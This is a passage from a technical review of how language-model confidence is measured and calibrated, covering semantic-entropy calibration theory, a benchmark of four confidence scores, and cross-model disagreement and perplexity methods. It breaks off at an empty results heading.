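The first term is the adapter's average loss on the model's answers, and the second is the model's average semantic entropy, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. If the model answers 72 in 60% of its samples and 70 in the rest, and the adapter gives each a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.02. The gap is zero when the adapter predicts the proportions exactly. Computing the gap doesn't require the correct answers, so the theory can predict whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions even when their answers are unknown.

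The experimenters tested each model in all three reply styles, for a total of 15 cases. The base model was also well calibrated in the cases where the gap was small. The gap and the calibration error were both large in the cases with step-by-step reasoning and in one other, where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

This fits the theory, but most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which differ in many ways besides predictability. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are stronger evidence, because they were direct answers that were both hard to predict and poorly calibrated. But they are only one of 15 cases, all from one family of models and one set of questions. A small adapter could also fail to predict answers that the network represents in a form the adapter can't easily use. A stronger test would change how predictable a model's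 answers are while keeping the reply style the same.

### Where the theory stops

The theory guarantees calibration only on the text a model was trained on, and no developer pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training on very large and varied text makes a base model behave as if it had been trained on GSM8K questions. Outsiders can't check this for most models because the training data are not public.

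The prompt also has to look familiar, and the model has to distinguish between kinds of question. A model that is overconfident on trivia and underconfident on mathematics can still be calibrated on a mixture of the two, but to be calibrated on each separately, it must be able to tell them apart. This was probably easy with four such different sets of questions. It would be harder with questions that look alike but differ in how often the model gets them right.

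Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory not to apply to TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about popular misconceptions. The questions are selected because many people answer them wrongly, so they are not typical of the training text. In the theory, the "right" answer is whatever follows the question in the data, so it is true only if the data are accurate.

Questions with several right answers create the opposite problem. If a calibrated model divides its probability equally between three right answers, its confidence in each is one third, which is also how often it will match a single reference answer, but all its answers are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. As the number of correct answers to a question rose, the model became more accurate, but most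 methods of estimating its confidence gave lower values.

The measurements also depend on the language model Qwen3-14B wherever it grouped the answers. It can raise the confidence by merging answers that differ, or lower it by splitting answers that agree. But base models were also well calibrated on the short mathematics answers, which a program compared as text, so Qwen3-14B's grouping is unlikely to have produced the main result.

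Using this calibration requires a base model, solved examples in the prompt and many samples for each question. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study how to reduce these requirements, and they left open whether some kinds of training could similarly calibrate stated confidence.

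## Four confidence methods compared on 685,000 scientific answers

Apple's theory gives no reason to expect calibration from a post-trained model that reasons before it answers, though many people now use models of this kind. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, compared four sources of confidence on such models, using the same replies for all four. (*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, cited in earlier sections, appears to be a later version of this study, so it isn't separate evidence.)

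The study covers 19 open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, including base models, ordinary chat models and reasoning models. Most come from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, and two are DeepSeek models built on Llama and Qwen. One model, Magistral, ran both with and without reasoning, making 20 versions in all.

### Letter probabilities and polarisation

The first experiment repeats the comparison OpenAI made for GPT-4, using about 25,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the school science test ARC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each prompt contained three solved examples. Confidence was the rescaled probability of the chosen letter. Reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

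The base models often didn't follow the answer format. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one that put the most probability on the four answer letters, averaged over the three kinds of model. With this prompt, the letters received 99% of the probability in chat models but only 24% in base models. Another prompt would have raised the base models' figure to 59%. The comparison therefore put the base models at a disadvantage, but their probabilities were still more spread out than those of the post-trained models.

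Post-training raised the ECE, as OpenAI had found, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. It more consistently caused polarisation, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one option for almost every question. Most of the chat models showed polarisation, with a few exceptions from Mistral.

Polarisation is different from overconfidence. A model that gives confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to answers that are right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time is overconfident but not polarised. Its confidences still separate better answers from worse ones, and subtracting 0.2 from each would calibrate them. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 and is right 98% of the time is polarised but well calibrated.

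A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are polarised. Suppose a polarised model gives 0.98 to every answer. Its ECE is 0.03 on a school exam where it gets 95% right and 0.48 on a graduate exam where it gets half right, although its confidence is equally uninformative on both. Müller and colleagues show two calibration plots from their results in which the scores with no meaningful relation to correctness have the lower ECE. They recommend reporting ECE only together with a calibration plot and other measures.

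The same problem affects one of the paper's conclusions. ECE was much higher on GPQA and the mathematics questions than on MMLU. The paper concludes from this that letter probabilities work for recalling facts but become unreliable when a question requires reasoning. However, a fully polarised model's ECE equals its error rate, so it rises on any harder test, whether or not the test involves reasoning.

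They also argue that temperature scaling cannot repair polarisation, because the gaps between logits have become so large that the differences among them are mostly noise. They did not test this. Suppose the leading option is 10 logits ahead of its only rival on one question and 14 ahead on another. Both probabilities round to 1.00, but at a temperature of 5 they become 0.88 and 0.94. If larger gaps tend to go with right answers, that difference is still informative. In Damani and colleagues' model with right-or-wrong rewards, for example, answer-token probabilities were badly calibrated but still ranked answers fairly well. Each model has to be checked separately, and a plot with ten or so bins can't show whether large gaps are noise, because nearly every answer falls into the last bin.

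### Why some reasoning models keep their probabilities spread

The reasoning models fell into two groups. After reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, as most chat models did without reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 kept more probability on the other letters and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weigh several options as they reason, while the others commit to one.

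Model size doesn't explain the difference. The polarised models have 20, 24 and 120 billion parameters, and the others have 30, 32 and 70 billion. Models from the same company fall in the same group, so the researchers suspect the companies' training methods, which are mostly secret. But there are only six reasoning models, and models from one company resemble each other in many ways, so another shared feature could be the cause.

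The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. In the second experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 4,300 and 6,800 tokens per reply on GPQA, while the gpt-oss models averaged between 1,750 and 2,850. Longer reasoning may cover more alternatives. It may also make a model stray from the requested format, which could spread probability across the letters for reasons unrelated to doubt. Qwen3 gave no usable letter on about a quarter of the questions before the experimenters forced every answer to be a letter and allowed longer reasoning.

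The result for Magistral is the least certain. It almost never finished its reasoning, so the experimenters cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer with one letter. Its polarisation might have been different if it had stopped by itself.

Ma and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen3 model gave nearly every final number in its mathematics solutions a probability close to 1. The spread that Müller and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the model version or the multiple-choice format, and may not hold for Qwen3 in general.

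### One set of replies, four scores

The second experiment used 12 chat and reasoning models but no base models, because those followed the instructions too poorly. It drew 250 questions from each of seven datasets, except ARC, which supplied 250 from its easy half and 250 from its hard half. Each model wrote ten replies to every prompt, with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average length of these replies in tokens.

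| Dataset | Content | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 school and university subjects | 500 | 1,310 |
| ARC, easy half | School science | 368 | 851 |
| ARC, hard half | School science | 387 | 880 |
| SciQ | Science exams | 355 | 830 |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 1,123 | 4,194 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 273 | 610 |
| SVAMP | Simple mathematics with distracting details | 205 | 398 |
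| SciBench | University science calculations | 1,029 | 4,086 |

GSM8K, SVAMP and SciBench questions require a free-form numerical answer. The other questions are multiple-choice, and the experimenters turned each into four prompts, each with one option for the model to reason about and judge correct or incorrect. This removes any preference for a particular letter or position. However, 595,000 of the 685,000 replies are therefore judgments of a single option, which is an easier task than producing an answer. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

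**Stated confidence.** After each reply, the model gave a probability that its answer was correct. Most models used only a few values, nearly all of them high. The chat models' stated confidence had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, and the gpt-oss models did best, especially on the hard questions of GPQA and SciBench. The gpt-oss models were also among the polarised models in the letter experiment, so a model can state useful confidence even when its token probabilities are nearly all the same. Testing one of these measures therefore doesn't show how good the other is.

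**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. Most models put nearly all the probability on one of the two options, and for several models that option was almost always "true". Müller and colleagues suggest that the model is already committed to one line of reasoning by the time it is asked, and conclude that P(True) can't measure uncertainty in this setting.

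This verdict is harsher than other tests support. In Li and colleagues' comparison, P(True) ranked the answers of Llama and Qwen models fairly well. The long workings may explain part of the difference, but the evaluation method also matters. A calibration plot treats 0.97 and 0.9999 as nearly the same confidence, whereas AUROC uses their order. The plots show clearly that raw P(True) is unusable as a probability here, but they are weaker evidence that it contains no information.

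**Claim-conditioned probability** estimates the model's certainty about each word while ignoring differences in phrasing. The experimenters multiplied these estimates over the whole reply. If every token scored 0.99, a reply of 205 tokens would get a confidence of 0.13, and one of 500 tokens would get 0.007. Even at 0.999 per token, a reply of 4,194 tokens would get only 0.015. The scores collapsed towards zero and showed no meaningful relation to accuracy. Mistakes by the entailment model made this worse, since a single low value pulls down the entire product.

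Fadeeva and colleagues designed the measure for single claims of a few words, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works on such claims. A geometric mean would have removed the effect of length, but the study tested only the product.

**Answer consistency** sets a reply's confidence to the share of the ten replies that reached the same answer. If seven replies mark an option correct and three mark it incorrect, each of the seven gets 0.7 and each of the three gets 0.3. A numerical reply without a usable number gets 0. SciBench answers include units and can be written in many forms, so Llama 3.3 70B was used to identify matching answers.

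This was the only one of the four methods whose confidence reliably rose with accuracy, on both multiple-choice and numerical questions. The replies also varied more on GPQA and SciBench, where the models made more mistakes. However, the method takes a lot of computation. Qwen3's reasoning model wrote an average of 6,827 tokens per reply on GPQA, so ten replies for each of four options came to about 270,000 tokens per question.

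The labels seem reliable, at least on MMLU. When the researchers had three different models judge 10,000 of Llama 3.3 70B's replies, all three agreed on 97.7% of them. They did not repeat this check on SciBench, where matching the answers is harder.

### Does this contradict Apple's results?

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how often a model's samples agree, and reported that post-training and step-by-step reasoning each break calibration. Müller and colleagues, however, found the same kind of score reliable in models that were post-trained and reasoned step by step. The two studies share a dataset (GSM8K) and three chat models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 8B).

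Much of the conflict comes from the studies using different measures. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues used ECE, AUROC and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighting every non-empty bin equally. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rises linearly with confidence, but the two can still differ widely. If answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the correlation is perfect, although the first group is underconfident by 0.2.

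On the multiple-choice questions, the scoring method also produces some of the correlation. When ten verdicts on an option split five to five, half are right regardless of what the model knows. When they split seven to three, either the seven are right or the three are, so the accuracy at a confidence of 0.3 is one minus the accuracy at 0.7. So accuracy must be higher in the upper bins than in the lower ones whenever majorities are right more than half the time.

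Suppose majorities are right 60% of the time, whether the vote is six to four or unanimous. The correlation between confidence and accuracy would still be 0.90, because accuracy would be 0.4 in the four bins below 0.5, 0.5 in the middle bin and 0.6 in the five above it. If most votes were unanimous, the ECE would be close to 0.4. The 90,000 numerical replies are better evidence because wrong numbers can differ from one another, so the minority isn't automatically right when the majority is wrong.

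Even for numerical answers, Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common answer to each question, while Müller and colleagues defined a confidence for every reply. Suppose that for every question, six of ten replies give the right number and the other four give four different wrong ones. The most common answer is right and has a confidence of 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.4. If every reply is scored, the six right ones have a confidence of 0.6 and the four wrong ones have 0.1, so the error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The error is lower because the wrong replies' confidence of 0.1 is close to their accuracy of zero.

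The number of samples matters less. Each reply is counted as agreeing with itself, which raises its confidence slightly. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.6, replies with that answer have an average confidence of 0.64 with ten samples and 0.61 with fifty. The standard deviation is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with fifty.

In Apple's detailed results on competition mathematics, the post-trained versions of Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.15 when they reasoned, several times the errors of their base versions when answering directly. Ministral 8B's error was at most 0.14 in all three reply styles, and Mistral Large's was between 0.19 and 0.31. These errors are much larger than those of a good base model, but they do not make the confidence useless, because accuracy can still rise steadily with confidence when the error is 0.10 to 0.15.

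Müller and colleagues graph the ECE of answer consistency but don't list the values, so readers can't match the two sets of errors model by model. Their ranking of the four methods doesn't conflict with Apple's findings. It also doesn't test Apple's claim that base models are better, because the second experiment had no base models.

An earlier OpenAI experiment supports this conclusion. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, put each question to several OpenAI models 100 times and scored the most common answer. Accuracy rose with the answer's frequency in every model, but it roughly equaled the frequency only for o1-preview, a reasoning model. Post-training and reasoning can leave answer consistency close to calibrated in some models, even though the theory doesn't predict it.

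### What the design leaves open

Müller and colleagues compared existing models without training any, so they can't tell which step of post-training causes polarisation. Some of their comparisons also pair models from different releases: base Llama 3.1 70B with chat Llama 3.3 70B, and base Mistral Small 3.1 with chat Mistral Small 3.2. Apple's comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B is better evidence about the cause.

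All the questions were in English. Their answers could be checked, which makes agreement between replies easy to count. For an essay or a summary, someone would first have to decide which replies agree, and this is already difficult with semantic entropy when answers are a single sentence. Müller and colleagues left semantic entropy out because they regard it as a method for single claims rather than whole replies, and because it would have required too much computation.

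The effective samples are also smaller than the number of answers. Ten replies to one prompt are not independent, so the sample for each numerical dataset's plot is 250 questions. If 25 of them fall into one bin, the accuracy for that bin has a standard error of up to 0.10.

The experimenters sampled every reply at the same temperature. They argue that other temperatures would mainly change how much the replies vary, and would not affect the comparison of methods. This may be true of stated confidence, but answer consistency measures that variation. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, a better temperature cut the calibration error of this kind of score by almost two thirds in one case. The good calibration of answer consistency in this study therefore applies only to the tested models at the tested temperature, and a developer who uses another temperature would have to measure it again.

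## Disagreement between the answers of five models

Answer consistency was the most reliable of the four scores that Müller and colleagues compared, but it assigns a confidence of 1 to a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. Another model that has not learned the mistake will probably answer differently, which can reveal the error. Researchers compared neural networks this way well before they applied the idea to chatbots.

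### Ensembles of separately trained networks

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks, typically five, on the same data with a proper scoring rule. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the $M$ networks' probabilities:

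$$p_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Where the training data settle the answer, every network has to fit it, so the networks agree. Where the data leave the answer open, nothing pulls the networks together, and their random differences lead to different predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure this disagreement as

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p_E), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

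The KL divergence is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Ma and colleagues' dropout estimate is the average of the same divergences, taken over several runs of one network instead of over several networks.

In one test, the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits and then classified letters, which they had never seen. Adding networks to the ensemble made its predictions on letters less certain, while it stayed certain about digits. The dropout method remained highly confident about some letters. But the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so separately trained networks can still make the same confident error.

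Small networks like these are cheap to train five times. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that training even one additional large language model costs too much for this purpose, so they use existing models. The other models should give a range of plausible answers, should not be near copies of the model under test, and should be about equally good if their answers are to count equally. Models of similar size from different companies roughly meet these conditions. Hamidieh explains in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that this simple choice worked better than more complex ones. One alternative, adding random noise to the weights of the model under test and comparing the model with the altered copies, helped less.

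Using models from different companies also changes what disagreement means. The members of a deep ensemble differ only by chance, whereas commercial models also differ in their training data, post-training and general ability. They may therefore disagree because one knows more than the others or words its answers differently.

### Three measures from the similarity of answers

Hamidieh and colleagues use only the text of the answers, so their method also works when a company hides token probabilities. They convert each answer to an embedding and compute the similarity $s$ between two answers, which is 1 if the answers are identical. The target model, whose answers are in doubt, gives $n$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Each of $m$ other models also gives $n$ answers, written $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ for model $i$.

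Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the target's disagreement with itself:

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the gap between the target's similarity to itself and its average similarity to the other models:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s\bigl(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

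Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is meant to estimate how far the target model is from an ideal model. Since nobody has an ideal model, the other models substitute for it. Total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and EU.

Suppose the target model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other, so AU is 0. If their similarity to the other models' answers averages 0.2, EU is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and TU is also 0.8. The table compares this case with two others.

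| The target's answers | Similarity to itself | Similarity to others | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with small variations | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, the same every time | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, different every time | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The repeated error has the lowest AU of the three, and the varying error has the lowest EU. Only TU is higher for both errors than for the right answer.

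The two self-similarity terms cancel in the sum, because AU subtracts the term and EU adds it:

$$\text{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s\bigl(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

TU is therefore the target's average dissimilarity to the other models. Hamidieh and colleagues present it as a combination of two kinds of uncertainty, but computing it doesn't require comparing the target's answers with one another. The target's consistency affects TU only indirectly, since answers that vary widely can't all be close to the other models' answers.

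EU is also harder to estimate than TU. The formula for AU, unlike the one for TU, includes comparisons of each answer with itself. With only two answers per model, two of the four comparisons are of this kind, which halves AU and makes EU too high by the same amount.

*CoE* (2026) instead measures the uncertainty of a whole group of models. It sorts all the models' answers into shared clusters by meaning, then splits the group's uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each model and the models' divergence from their common average. Suppose four models always answer 1932 and a fifth always answers 1930. The group's divergence is 0.50, a single number for the question. If different answers have a similarity of 0, EU is 1 for the fifth model and 0.25 for each of the other four. EU therefore identifies the model that disagrees, which is useful if the majority is right.

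### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model served as the target in turn, on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. The tasks were seven kinds of question answering, school mathematics, translation from German and news summarisation. A larger Llama model judged whether the target's first answer was correct. AU and TU each used ten sampled answers, all from the target for AU and two from each of the five models for TU.

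The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five target models. (The translation row averages the results for the individual models, because the paper's own averages for that task contradict them.)

| Task | Average accuracy | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 63% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Translation (WMT16) | 94% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
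| Summaries (XSum) | 23% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Search questions (NQ-open) | 50% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 52% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Scientific papers (QASPER) | 37% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. The HotpotQA result is much better supported, because the five models together gave about 183 wrong answers on HotpotQA, compared with only 23 on CoQA. With so few errors, one or two questions can change a model's AUROC considerably.

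TU also outperformed AU on SimpleQA with two larger commercial models. For GPT-4o, TU had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for AU. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AUROCs were 0.58 and 0.53, so even TU separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the ten tasks and took the 5% of answers with the lowest AU to test whether the method catches confident errors. Among these, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones, and the difference was smaller among answers with higher AU. Some earlier methods consult another model only when the first one's answers vary, so they would miss the cases where the comparison helps most.

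More samples from the target did not make up for the lack of other models. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, twenty answers from the target gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions, where agreement with two large models revealed its errors better than 100 of its own samples did. Both results would be expected if a model repeats many of its errors across samples.

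TU looks less dominant when compared with a wider range of methods. With Mistral as the target model, it had the best average AUROC over eight tasks (0.72, against 0.64 for the next best method and 0.58 for semantic entropy), but it ranked first on only four of them. On school mathematics, TU reached only 0.61, well below SelfCheckGPT's 0.77.

The improvement in selective answering was modest. When each system declined the most uncertain fifth of the questions, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU on HotpotQA, and 70.2% and 69.0% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, TU did worse than AU, with 73.0% against 75.0%.

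Running five models also takes more memory or more time. On one graphics processor, the TriviaQA test took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one, because the program had to load each model in turn. Using five processors in parallel cut the time for TU to 78 seconds, but they could also have split the sampling from a single model.

### When disagreement is a sign of error

One might expect the method to work best where models disagree most. Hamidieh and colleagues found the opposite. For each task they computed two numbers from the sets of questions that the models answered correctly. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets for two models, their overlap is

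$$J = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

averaged over all pairs of models. The oracle gain $G$ is the extra accuracy from always picking a model that is right, if there is one, compared with using the best single model throughout.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If both are right on 50 of the same questions, $J$ is 50/70 = 0.71, and at least one model is right on 70 questions, so $G$ is 10 percentage points. If both are right on only 30 of the same questions, each model also answers 30 correctly that the other misses, so $J$ is 30/90 = 0.33 and $G$ is 30 points.

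Across the tasks, the AUROC of EU correlated at 0.72 with $J$ and −0.72 with $G$. Disagreement is most informative when the models give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. Factual questions with one right answer and many plausible wrong ones fit this pattern well.

But the correlations come from only about ten tasks, and $J$ and $G$ both depend on accuracy. If two models are each right 95% of the time, $J$ is at least 0.9 and $G$ is at most 5 points, whatever the models' particular strengths. CoQA and translation had both high accuracy and high overlap, so the results can't fully separate the effects of shared knowledge and easy questions.

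If the models are strong on different questions, the target may be the only one that answers correctly. Suppose it does so every time, and its answers have a similarity of 0.2 to those of the other models. AU is then 0, and EU and TU are 0.8. These are the same values as for the repeated error, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

This may explain Llama's results on school mathematics, where it had the highest accuracy of the five models (69%, against 35% for Mistral and 39% for Gemma). AU alone had an AUROC of 0.73, but TU had only 0.63. EU had an AUROC of 0.35, so Llama's right answers usually had a higher EU than its wrong ones. Weaker models gained from the comparison on the same task. But greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because TU was also worse than AU for Llama on NQ-open (0.71 against 0.81), where two of the other models were more accurate.

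Comparing a target with weaker models can still be useful. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues tested targets as large as Qwen2.5-32B against models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. TU remained better than AU at every target size, although the AUROC of both tended to fall as the target grew. A developer with one of the best available models would still need to test whether comparing it with weaker models reveals its mistakes on the questions that matter.

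When a task has many good answers, dissimilarity between them is a poor indicator of error. Two accurate summaries of an article, for example, may emphasise different facts. On XSum, EU had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. TU still did better than AU there on average, but it did slightly worse for Llama and Qwen, the two models whose answers AU ranked most accurately.

Some of the apparent disagreement is only a difference in wording. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the embeddings with an entailment model and measured similarity as the probability that one answer implies the other. The average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 for TU but hardly changed for AU. The stricter comparison probably helps TU more because models from different companies phrase the same fact differently, while a single model tends to reuse its own phrasing.

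Models can also disagree on multiple-choice questions because they prefer certain letters. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models four times, moving each option to a new letter every time. Llama-3.2-1B chose A in 81% of its replies to the original versions, so it seemed to know the answer whenever A was correct. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' shared correct answers followed the letter of the correct option rather than the question's content, largely because of this one model. Ali recommends rotating the options and counting a question as known only if the model gets it right in every position. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among four letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing so.

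None of these checks helps if the other models make the same mistake as the target model. *CUSP* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, notes that a group of models can agree closely on a wrong answer.

### Turning disagreement into a probability

Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as better calibrated than AU, but they support this with AUROC and selective accuracy, which measure only discrimination. A TU of 0.8 is an average dissimilarity and doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong.

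Isotonic regression on labelled questions could convert TU to a probability, but one conversion may not suit every task. When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all their tasks and models, the AUROC was 0.746 for TU and 0.707 for AU. This gain of about 0.04 is half the average gain within single tasks, probably because the same dissimilarity means different things in a summary and in a one-word answer.

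*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) uses disagreement between answers to estimate the chance that the majority is right. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each prompted to reason in a different style, answer a question and vote. If they disagree, the same model reads their reasoning and rates features such as how strong the minority's arguments are and how much evidence the two sides share. Logistic regression then combines these ratings with the size of the majority to produce the estimate. On 2,750 questions from four datasets, the average ECE was 0.036, compared with 0.084 for the majority's share of the vote. AUROC rose from 0.770 to 0.802.

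The ratings improved the ranking somewhat, but most of the improvement in calibration probably comes from fitting to labelled answers. A version that used embedding distances instead of the ratings had an AUROC of 0.773, hardly better than counting votes, but its ECE was 0.040. Logistic regression on the vote share alone might do nearly as well.

Copies of one model also share its knowledge, so their votes resemble answer consistency more than disagreement between models. In a small additional test, Jiang used teams that also included Llama 3.1 8B. These teams disagreed less often, but their vote share better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and from 0.65 to 0.68 on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. This suggests that a dissenting vote is more informative when it comes from a different model.

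*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of a subset of models, chosen separately for each yes-or-no question. One version starts with the most confident model and adds others until disagreement within the group rises too far. On TruthfulQA, where the models judged whether given answers were true, the best combination was less well calibrated than the best single model (an ECE of about 0.38, compared with 0.19), but it ranked the answers better.

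Leaving out dissenting models may be part of the problem. If four models give "yes" probabilities of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.2, their average is 0.78. Without the last model, the average is 0.97, so the method discards disagreement that should have lowered its confidence.

Kruse and colleagues also predicted outcomes for hospital patients. For stays of at least three days, their method had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a plain average of all the models. However, the paper reports a Brier score of 0.41 for the plain average, which should not be much above 0.32 with an ECE of 0.07, since $a(1-a)$ is at most 0.25 and the average squared gap can't exceed the average gap. We therefore can't tell from these figures which method is better calibrated.

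Weighting the models is an alternative to leaving some out. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) prompts three leading models for a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, then combines these probabilities using Cooke weighting, a method developed for panels of human experts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the combination had the lowest Brier score and logarithmic loss, though the best single model was slightly more accurate. These two scores are better evidence of useful probabilities than AUROC alone would be. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) trains a system on patterns of agreement between models and reports that the resulting probabilities are better calibrated than the models' own confidences.

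## A second model that scores the first model's answer

The methods in the previous section need several models to write answers, which a program then compares. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) propose a check that takes less computation. The first model answers once, and a second model processes the question and that answer without writing anything. For each token of the answer, the second model computes the probability that it would have written the same token. Suppose the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model that puts most of its probability on 1941 will give "1942" a low probability, however certain the first model was.

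### Two measures of surprise

Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how improbable the second model finds the answer:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the first model's answer and $p_v$ is the second model's probability. CMP is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and CMP is 10. If both probabilities are 0.5, CMP is 2. A high value suggests an error. Like semantic entropy, though, CMP is not a probability, and Gorbett and Jana measure only how well it ranks answers.

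Cross-model entropy (CME) comes from the same pass. It averages the entropy of the second model's probabilities over the positions in the answer:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} p_v(k \mid x, y_{<t})\log p_v(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "1941" and "1942" are single tokens, and the second model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. CMP is 50 if the first model wrote 1942 and 1.02 if it wrote 1941, but CME is 0.10 in both cases. For a one-token answer, CME measures only the second model's doubt about the question.

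An older method also relies on a second model's doubt about the question. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) paired GPT-4's answers with Llama 2's confidence in its own answers to the same questions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selective accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.5% using GPT-4's stated confidence, even though Llama 2 was the weaker model. The paper's explanation is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. A second model's uncertainty therefore partly reflects the general difficulty of the question rather than a mistake in a particular answer.

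### Results on seven models

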